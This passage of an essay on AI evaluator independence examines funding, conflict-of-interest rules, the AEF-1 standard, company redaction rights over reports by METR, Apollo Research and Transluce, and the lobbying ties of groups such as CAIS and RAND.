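A group can refuse money from people with a stake in its findings. METR does this, and now turns down gifts from leading AI developers and their employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to gifts from such employees if those gifts made up less than half of its funding and senior decision-makers were excluded.

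The usual reply is that refusing funding shrinks the field. METR's $71 million suggests that a well-known group can afford to refuse, but Transluce would have lost more than a third of its 2025 revenue under the same rule. If only famous groups can afford to be independent, there will be fewer evaluators to check one another's work.

Evaluators that refuse money still depend on developers for access. METR uses large amounts of free computing on the developers' models, and it can study a company's internal systems only if the company agrees. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had some protection because it was free to publish its main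 conclusions and tell readers about the redactions, but Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

Long-term core grants deal with a different part of the problem. Suppose the battery donor promised $2 million a year for five years, for any purpose, with no right to cancel. The analysts could publish a low fire count in the first year without risking their salaries. They might feel less free in the fourth year, when the institute would need to ask for a renewal. A long grant postpones the consequences of displeasing the donor, but the institute will eventually have to face them if half its budget still comes from one person.

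Many small donors would be better protection, since no single one could threaten the budget. METR's *Why donate?* credits "a wide range of independent donors" with keeping its evaluations trustworthy. But finding enough of them is difficult. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety nonprofit, tried to raise $6 million at the end of 2025, and about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

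These donors gave an average of more than $5,000 each, so many of them were not especially small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports Epoch and METR, then added $1.6 million in matching money, nearly half of the combined total. Before the major new donations arrived, MIRI expected to spend a lot of time on fundraising in 2026. An appeal to the public may also reward alarming findings, because people give more readily to fight a danger than to learn that it is smaller than they thought.

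### Money that passes through a third party

The remaining remedy accepts that AI developers will pay, but stops them from choosing who gets the money. The White House's voluntary agreement doesn't do this. Under it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are each supposed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor hired this way knows that the company can pick someone else next time.

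Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite as a warning the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. Each developer might pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which comes to $9.5 million for a company that spends $19 billion a year and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different company after a set period so that they don't grow too close to one client.

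In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed giving a similar job to a new federal clearinghouse. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance a group of auditors who met the clearinghouse's standards. When a model needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign one of these auditors. The money would still come from developers, but they would have no say in who audited their models.

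The last column of this table follows from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | What an unhappy developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation paid for by donations, as at METR | Donors | Evaluator and developer agree to work together | Refuse access |
| White House agreement | The developer | The developer | Hire someone else |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Developers, perhaps with charities | The fund | Stop paying in |
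| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Opt out |

The clearinghouse would be an improvement for individual auditors, because an auditor wouldn't lose its next assignment over a harsh report on one company, as long as the clearinghouse approved of the work. But if harsh reports led two or three large developers to opt out, the clearinghouse would lose much of its income, and its managers would know this when they set the standards. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose, as a partial answer, that developers promise money and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either.

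### Who would run the fund

Any pooled fund needs a governor that both companies and the public trust. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modeled on FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers and gets its money from them. After his proposal, in July 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing bonds paid the agencies that rated them.

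FINRA's safeguard is a board on which public members outnumber the industry's. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the public members' conflicts of interest can change over time, until the board no longer puts the public first. They therefore propose that only funders outside the industry pay for writing the standards, while developers could pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. They think industry can fund and staff most of what is missing but can't supply a neutral body to bring everyone together.

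Even a well-run fund could pay for the wrong audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Even if the governor picks the evaluator, developers will still influence the audit if they shape the list of risks to test.

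Public funding would avoid reliance on developers' money. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, recorded the concern that companies can capture the auditors they hire, and favored more federal support for independent auditing. But Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, which is one reason he sees a role for donors.

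Political pressure may be the larger problem. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal acknowledges that federal agencies face growing partisan influence and that recent Supreme Court decisions will make neutral technical oversight harder. Partly for this reason, it would have a federal body oversee private auditors instead of doing the audits itself, but the same pressure could reach the officials who run the clearinghouse. If the state paid for the battery institute's fire count, the analysts would no longer need the donor, but they would need the support of a governor who may already have promised to sign the ban.

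## What AI evaluators and measurement groups have adopted

Pooled funds and clearinghouses may take years to set up. Until then, evaluators have to deal directly with the companies whose models they test. The evaluators have written their own rules for these dealings, mostly since a dispute in the winter of 2024–25 over who had paid for a mathematics test.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished problems it had created to measure how good AI models are at advanced mathematics. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to disclose that OpenAI had supported the project.

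Besides funding FrontierMath, OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which followed complaints from contributors and others. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI was still finalizing those 50 when it published this, so when OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch AI couldn't yet check it against problems whose answers OpenAI had never seen.

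Epoch AI was free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore test each version of a model on them as often as it liked, but its competitors couldn't. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Nobody produced evidence that it broke this promise or that o3's score was wrong.

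The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming it as FrontierMath's funder. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 launch, so OpenAI's funding was not public for about six weeks.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know either. The contract was only partly to blame, because it allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch AI told only some of them. Some of the mathematicians might well have refused to help an AI developer measure its own progress if they had known.

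Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open. It promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. These are good rules, but they still let a company own the next test, and OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of problems. Epoch AI's ban on lobbying doesn't prevent this, since a company can own a test without wanting any law changed.

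*Audit Cards* (2025) analyzed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the kind of access they had to the models.

### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the other founding members as METR, RAND, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, AVERI and a Princeton University project that ranks AI agents.

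Evaluators therefore wrote their own rules. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, as first author, alongside people from METR and SecureBio. Insiders know where the pressure comes from, but they also have a reason to avoid rules that their own organizations would fail. The Forum got some outside support from the European AI Office, which endorsed key provisions, but the Office isn't a complete outsider because it pays METR for technical assistance.

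AEF-1 requires that the system provider, the company that supplies the AI model, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Under this rule, OpenAI couldn't present its own subsidiary as an independent evaluator of its models. But a company can influence an evaluator without controlling it. An evaluator that earned a third of its income from one company might still run its own affairs, but its director would hesitate to displease that company.

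AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it, as Transluce explains. This requirement allows very different policies, and the Forum's members have adopted policies that differ widely.

AEF-1 also sets a requirement for each evaluation: "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." A checklist turns this into specific questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. The checklist is probably the most useful part of AEF-1, because outsiders can check a "No" against someone's work history, while a general promise of independence is hard to disprove.

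The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that prompted Bak-Coleman's first essay, sets out conditions for embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI developer with access much like an employee's. They should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on what they find. An AI developer shouldn't own or govern them, or have other significant business with them.

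The letter also calls on companies to protect evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, so that they are reasonably safe from retaliatory lawsuits and confident that their funding will continue. Protecting future funding goes further than a ban on tying fees to results, since a company under such a ban can still pay in full for a harsh report and then decline to order another.

The letter calls for terms like those in AEF-1 to be codified and enforced, and names METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. For now, evaluators follow AEF-1 by choice, and outsiders have trouble checking whether they do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to evaluation projects in Africa and to international joint testing exercises, but had to judge independence from outward signs because the contracts were secret. FrontierMath shows how much a secret contract can contain.

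### METR, Apollo Research and Transluce

Three evaluators that want to stay independent of AI developers have quite different rules about money. The table draws on METR's description of itself, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and Transluce's policy as of November 2026.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from AI developers | Refuses it | Generally charges a market rate for its work, and takes no other grants or investments from clients | May accept it, including fees for evaluations |
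| Gifts from their employees | Refuses them | No rule in its published norms | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue |
| Free use of AI models | Accepts it | No rule in its published norms | May accept it, and discloses it in the research that used it |
| Staff with a financial interest in the company | Reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest | Removes them from the evaluation | Removes them if the interest is significant |

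Suppose the battery institute began testing one manufacturer's units. Under METR's approach, it would refuse money from the manufacturer and its staff but accept free batteries. Under Apollo's, it would charge the manufacturer the going rate. Under Transluce's, it would accept donations from the manufacturer's employees and publish how much of its budget those donations made up.

METR's rule is the strictest about money and the easiest for outsiders to understand. It covers gifts that AI company employees make themselves and gifts made "at the direction of" those employees, so they can't get around it by donating through a charitable fund. But METR also receives free model use from AI companies, which it describes as significant and uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If the companies withdrew this access, METR would have to fund that work another way or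 do less of it.

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should charge for their work, as people do in larger, established industries, at least until a better system exists. A fee for a defined job is easier to justify than a grant, because the evaluator can compare it with what similar work costs. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome and work that would lead to its results being misrepresented. These rules deal well with a client who wants to buy a particular answer, but they don't remove the incentive to please a client in the hope of getting the next contract. Apollo's published norms also include no promise to disclose what each client pays, so readers can't tell how much income it would lose if a client left.

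Transluce tells readers the most about where its money comes from. It promises to disclose whether anyone paid for an evaluation, and requires the AI developer to do the same, including when the developer uses the results to satisfy a regulator. As of early November 2026, it had done no paid evaluations. Transluce as an organization holds no shares in AI developers.

However, Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when making the gift, so the published shares would miss someone who left Anthropic last month with a fortune in its stock. There could be many such donors after Anthropic's stock market listing. Transluce could fix this by counting anyone who had worked for an AI developer in the past few years or still owned a large stake in one.

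The three policies would be hard to merge into one standard. If every evaluator followed METR's rule, Apollo would have to replace its fees with donations, and there may not be enough donors to fund every group. A standard that allowed fees would remove the main thing that distinguishes METR from a contractor. It would be easier to agree on a disclosure rule, since all three could report the money, fees and free computing they get from each company without changing what they accept.

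### What the checklist misses

People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first essay by sending him AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on December 3, 2026, Bak-Coleman (2026) complained that the standard runs to about 19 pages, compared with about one page for the medical journal editors' policy, but ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest.

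Bak-Coleman imagines a man named Andy who starts an AI company with his sister and persuades their father to invest. Andy gives his sister his shares, leaves, and founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

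Andy would still break AEF-1 if he kept quiet about the company's job offer, because the standard requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest and the offer is plainly one. But people filling in a form tend to answer only its questions, and the employment question covers only the present. *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman found three cases in which this mattered. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about working for both at once. It disclosed the job talks in the disclosure section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, even though the checklist has no question about such talks. The problem here is more with the checklist than with METR, although a stricter organization would have taken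 the person off the assessment.

His other two examples concern past work. A researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. A coauthor of a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI and is a named contributor to that model's system card. Such careers are ordinary in a small field, and a ban on them would leave few people who know how to test AI models, but disclosing each connection would take only one line.

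The rule on control also doesn't cover competitors. OpenAI can't control an evaluator that tests OpenAI's models, but Anthropic could, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares Anthropic held in it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

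Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He says the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he doesn't know whether Anthropic still holds its stake. OpenAI presumably knew about the investment and was satisfied. The public might not be, because either a harsh or a lenient report could look suspicious if readers learned of the stake later.

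Transluce's policy handles competitors better than the control rule does. It requires Transluce to report, alongside its findings, any funding from the developer's immediate competitors or their employees. This matters for Transluce's work for OpenAI, since Anthropic's employees supplied about five times as much of Transluce's 2025 revenue as OpenAI's employees did.

Conflicts of interest through relatives are harder to handle. Transluce removes people from an evaluation if they have a significant financial interest in the company, either directly or through a spouse, partner or dependent. This rule would not cover Andy's shares once his sister owned them. Staff cannot reasonably be expected to investigate every relative's finances, but an evaluator could ask them to report any close relative or friend who they know works for the company or owns a lot of its shares. METR already does something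 similar by disclosing its staff's social ties to AI companies.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't secure future access. An evaluator may worry that a company won't invite it back after a harsh report, and no form can make the company do so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR needs Anthropic's permission to study the company's internal systems, which looks a lot like operational dependence. A promise of several years' access, whatever the findings, would help more than adding a question to the checklist.

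The remaining gap is that evaluators don't have to disclose whether their donors own shares in AI companies. Adding a question about this would be easy, though a small evaluator might struggle to get an answer from a rich donor.

### What companies may remove from reports

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still lose control of its report if the company can change the text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it under its older agreement with METR. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, and reports that none of them altered its conclusions.

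The absence of redactions is reassuring, but the arrangement is a bad one. An evaluator who knows that the company can suppress a report may write a milder one, and readers can't tell from the absence of redactions whether this happened.

Anthropic agreed to better terms in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto their conclusions. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

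Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It would rather let evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. This is reasonable if the public trusts the evaluators and the company doesn't use secrecy to hide embarrassing information.

The first big test came three weeks later with METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the assessment, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

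Anthropic has let METR disagree with it publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, when the company had an obvious reason to prefer silence. This is some of the best evidence so far that the right to publish conclusions holds in practice.

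Readers still can't check those conclusions. In late November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on December 4 that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and refused to give the committee the full report (White, 2026). "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

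The committee therefore has to take METR's word for much of its case, which makes METR's conflict-of-interest rules more important. Because the evidence is secret, a critic who distrusts METR's staff cannot check the data, and can judge the work by little except who did it, who paid for it, and which staff were discussing jobs with the company.

OpenAI's terms differ somewhat. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

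Delaying a report can do as much harm as redacting it. If a legislative committee votes on the battery ban in three weeks and the manufacturer delays the fire report for four, the legislators will vote without it. A fixed maximum delay, such as 30 days, would give a company time to fix a security flaw before the public reads about it, but would stop the company from holding the report back until people lose interest.

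The Forum's letter has stricter terms than either company's. The table compares what each arrangement lets the company do.

| Arrangement | Can the company stop the report? | What can it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's older terms, in METR's October 2026 review | Yes | Any part |
| Anthropic's newer terms, in METR's November 2026 assessment | No, and METR may publish its conclusions | Any non-public information |
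| OpenAI's November 2026 agreements | No, but it can request a delay | Confidential information |
| The Forum's letter | No | Only what would harm critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, through a time-limited process |

Anthropic could argue that its redactions met even the Forum's standard, because methods that would help a competitor are a form of intellectual property. That category covers most of what happens inside an AI company. A better rule would let someone outside the company decide whether a redaction is necessary, much as the National Academies' review monitor decides whether a committee has answered its critics. With access to the full report, that person could tell the public whether the company had removed secrets or embarrassing material.

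More companies will soon have to settle such terms. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. The six companies in the agreement have until December 31, 2026 to hire outside auditors. The public won't learn much from this unless the auditors can publish what they find.

When Anthropic hired Accenture as an embedded evaluator, it acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

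The Forum's letter came out the same day as that announcement. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so whether it meets the letter's condition on other significant business depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic's models. The hiring deadline and the investment don't settle whether it meets that condition.

### The evaluators' own policy work

All these rules protect evaluators from the influence of AI companies. The published rules of Apollo Research and Transluce don't restrict the organizations' own lobbying or policy work, and METR describes its conflict policy in terms of the accuracy and impartiality of its assessments of companies. AEF-1's requirements on control and employment also concern companies. Of the measurement groups discussed here, only Epoch AI bans its own lobbying and policy recommendations.

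Apollo Research comes closest to separating its findings from lobbying, with a commitment to "presenting justifiable, grounded policy proposals derived from our work". This sets a standard for the proposals but doesn't separate the people who make them from the people who test models. One of Transluce's rules, by contrast, protects policy work by barring any funding that would "forbid areas of scientific inquiry or other work".

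The evaluators have good reasons to want this freedom. METR exists partly to give governments early warning of danger. It has policy staff and advises the European AI Office. It also developed an approach to scaling up safeguards as AI models become more capable, and many AI developers have built that approach into their own policies. Strict separation would keep officials away from some of the people who understand the evidence best.

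But policy work can create interests that the conflict rules don't cover. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. It called for evaluators to have the same access as employees. The argument is strong, but Apollo also reported that it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, and within two months OpenAI had chosen it as one. If governments or companies followed its advice, demand for Apollo's services would grow.

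Apollo disclosed both facts, so this isn't stealth advocacy in Pielke's sense. But its conflict rules cover staff members' financial interests in the company under evaluation, not any benefit to Apollo from a finding that current testing is inadequate. The same issue arises with the Forum's letter, because several signers of its call for more embedded evaluators run organizations that could do the work.

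The letter's signatories all signed in a personal capacity, which separates them from their employers in roughly the way that Brookings separates itself from its scholars. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) has a similar notice, which says that the views are Ajeya Cotra's and not those of her employer, METR. Cotra worried that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety before anyone had settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Her argument did little to promote evaluators' services, which suggests that staff can use such freedom to argue against their employer's commercial interest.

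Readers may also have trouble finding out what policy work an evaluator does. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists policy work, along with funding and relationships with AI companies, among the kinds of information that METR assigns to six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. Some secrecy is understandable when a government asks for private advice, but an evaluator that publishes its donors and keeps its legislative work private has disclosed only one of the pressures on its findings.

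A company would usually want an evaluator to find less danger, while campaigners for stricter laws would want it to find more. AEF-1's checklist could cover both pressures by including a question about whether the evaluator has backed any law or regulation that the findings would help or hurt. The people who decide how to measure a risk could also avoid drafting such laws until they have published their results.

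## What AI policy and campaign groups have adopted

Evaluators wrote their conflict rules mainly with AI companies in mind. Policy institutes and campaign groups have to worry at least as much that their own legislative goals will bias their research. A senator who gets a report from one of them would want to know whether the group keeps its lobbying in a separate organization and, if so, whether the two share directors or staff. The senator would also want to know whether the group names its donors and the amounts they gave, whether it has a public conflict-of-interest policy, and whether anyone outside the campaign reviews its research before release.

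The table gives the position on December 5, 2026. "None found" means that the group's published rules don't cover the point.

| Group | Separate lobbying, and shared people | Donors named with amounts | Conflict-of-interest policy | Outside review of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Separate Action Fund, but one person led both in 2024 | Not by the Action Fund | The Action Fund reports having one | Not checked |
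| RAND | Not checked | One large donor publishes its gifts; RAND's own list not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| METR | None found | Names, but no amounts | Yes | AI developers can require redactions; review by independent experts not checked |
| Apollo Research | None found | None found | Yes | OpenAI can require redactions; review by independent experts not checked |
| Transluce | None found | Shares of revenue from AI developers' employees | Yes | OpenAI can require redactions; review by independent experts not checked |
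| Epoch AI | Does no lobbying | Most large donations | Not checked | Not checked |
| Other policy and campaign groups: Future of Life Institute, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, GovAI, Georgetown's CSET, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Epoch AI gave up lobbying, while the Center for AI Safety has a sister organization to do it.

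### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco charity that does safety research, helps build the field and argues for safety standards, according to Benevity's *Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*. Its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was founded in July 2023 and describes itself as a nonpartisan advocacy organization and a 501(c)(4).

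The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and its Action Fund are more separate than the Center for American Progress and its Action Fund, which hires nobody directly. The CAIS Action Fund had four employees in 2024, including a full-time executive director, Varun Krovi, according to its tax return as republished by Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofits' filings.

Dan Hendrycks, however, helped lead both CAIS and the Action Fund in 2024. He spent five unpaid hours a week as the Action Fund's president that year. In June 2024 he was also the executive and research director of CAIS, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*. The two organizations also list the same office suite as their address.

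Sharing a research director matters much more for the findings than sharing an office. The person who probably had the most say over what CAIS studied also headed the Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047 in California in 2024. The bill would have required AI developers to build in a way to shut their models down, undergo yearly compliance checks and report safety incidents. Encode, then called Encode Justice, was another sponsor.

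A legislator could easily miss the connection. The CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* page lists only Krovi. The 2024 tax return names Hendrycks but reports no related organization, even though InfluenceWatch calls the Action Fund a sister organization of CAIS. The tax form's narrow definition of "related" may explain this, as with the Center for American Progress. The return also counts one of the Action Fund's two voting board members as independent, but on this form that mostly means the Action Fund doesn't pay the person, which tells readers little about ties to CAIS.

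The Action Fund spent about $2.4 million in 2024, including $501,237 in lobbying fees. It paid none in 2023, when it was getting started, according to its earlier return on Intellispect. Under the 501(h) limits, a charity would have to spend about $7 million a year to be allowed that much lobbying, which was a practical reason to have a second organization. For 2025, Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* (2026) gives a federal lobbying total of about $420,000, including $310,000 of in-house work, but the site couldn't verify the figure when it checked.

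Donors gave the Action Fund about $3.5 million in 2024. The fund leaves their names out of its public return, as the law allows, so outsiders can't tell whether the people paying for the lobbying also pay for CAIS's research. The fund reports in the return that its directors, officers and key employees agree to follow a conflict-of-interest policy when they join.

The Action Fund also lists "AI safety and policy research" among its main programs, alongside lobbying. This further blurs the division, because a reader could mistake a report from the lobbying organization for the charity's research. The two have very similar names, so the reader would have to check the cover carefully to see which one published it.

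None of these records suggests that the bill changed a finding at CAIS. But the arrangement depends on Hendrycks being able to ignore the bill when he decides what to study. Having someone who doesn't direct research run the Action Fund would be an easy improvement, since the job took five hours a week.

### RAND and the executive order

A sister organization would not have prevented the dispute over RAND's work on AI. The dispute was about an executive order, which isn't legislation, so RAND could have helped write all of it without the work counting toward a charity's lobbying limit.

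The executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 included reporting requirements for powerful AI systems. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). The evidence included a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to a summary on the news aggregator Best of AI. The summary also describes RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and a senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, as known effective altruists with ties to the administration.

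Critics also pointed to RAND's funding. RAND had received $15.5 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body*. The reporting requirements that RAND had advanced matched Open Philanthropy's own policy priorities. This overlap doesn't show that Open Philanthropy asked for them. RAND's staff may have wanted the same rules before receiving the grants, and Open Philanthropy may have funded them for that reason. A donor can advance a policy this way without giving the research organization any instructions.

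Liberty Nation reports that an AI researcher told Politico RAND had gone from being a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation". The researcher thought it was fine for RAND to help officials write up their own priorities, but not to be the first to recommend key provisions. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday answered that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results.

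A RAND spokesperson described the organization's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, according to a September 2024 letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee. This roughly matches what RAND's critic had complained about, so the two disagreed mainly about whether a research organization should make such recommendations.

The Senate letter called this description an attempt to minimize RAND's role. It cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, and noted that the order contained all six policy recommendations a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress. The testimony partly helps RAND, because publicly recommending a policy to Congress is the opposite of stealth advocacy, but writing the drafts in private is harder to defend.

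Forbidding researchers from proposing anything first also seems too strict. Officials often know little about a new technology, and they were free to reject RAND's text. If the battery institute sent the fire marshal a draft installation rule, the marshal might welcome it. The public would still want to know that the institute wrote the rule and that a donor with an interest in it paid for the work.

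RAND's reported defense was about its mission and didn't explain its safeguards. It left open whether the people who drafted the provisions had also worked on studies paid for by Open Philanthropy, and whether anyone had screened them for conflicts of interest. Once the government had announced the policy, RAND could answer most of this by publishing the text it had given the government, the names of the drafters, and the names of the donors who paid for their time.

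Members of the House Science Committee had a different complaint about the quality of research. In a letter quoted by DailyAI, they objected to AI research that had "failed to go through robust review processes, such as academic peer review". DailyAI links this complaint to a RAND report on AI and biological attacks. The complaint doesn't show that the report went unreviewed, but an organization that wants officials to act on its findings should make it easy to see who checked them.

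RAND's AI work may depend heavily on Open Philanthropy, though RAND as a whole doesn't, since it got roughly $280 million a year from the US government by the Quincy Institute's count. After a grant in July 2024, Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $6 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he allocated it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Open Philanthropy gave a further $2.5 million on the same terms in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025). The $2.5 million paid for a training program, a graduate school, a center for China studies, and a fund to produce information for policymakers.

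Funding without instructions protects the choice of research question, but in this case one executive decides how to spend it. If the donor gave mainly because it trusted Matheny, RAND's AI researchers have a reason to hope that he stays and that he and the donor continue to agree.

### The grant-maker's own rules

Coefficient Giving's conflict-of-interest policy for staff, as summarized publicly under its old name, Open Philanthropy, is in some ways stricter than the evaluators' policies. Staff who investigate grants must list family members, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially, wherever there might be an overlap with their work, and update the list at least once a year.

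The legal team then decides which of these ties are serious enough to need action. The staff member may have to tell the others who approve the grant, let an independent reviewer assess the grant, or withdraw. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, the sister of an evaluator named Andy held his shares in an AI company. Under this policy, Andy would have to list her if he investigated grants to AI groups.

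The policy allows for the field's small size by having the lawyers consider whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. That is sensible, but it probably means conflicts lead to recusal less often in AI safety than in a field with more experts. The lists are internal, so the public can't see how often anyone withdraws.

These rules are mainly about whether grants are fair, and they do much less to protect the findings that the grants pay for. They apply to the grant-maker's team and would not stop a grantee from worrying about what the main donor wants to hear. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor, dealt with one such worry by moving his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. The stake had grown to about $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, and grantees can't rely on every donor to give up as much.

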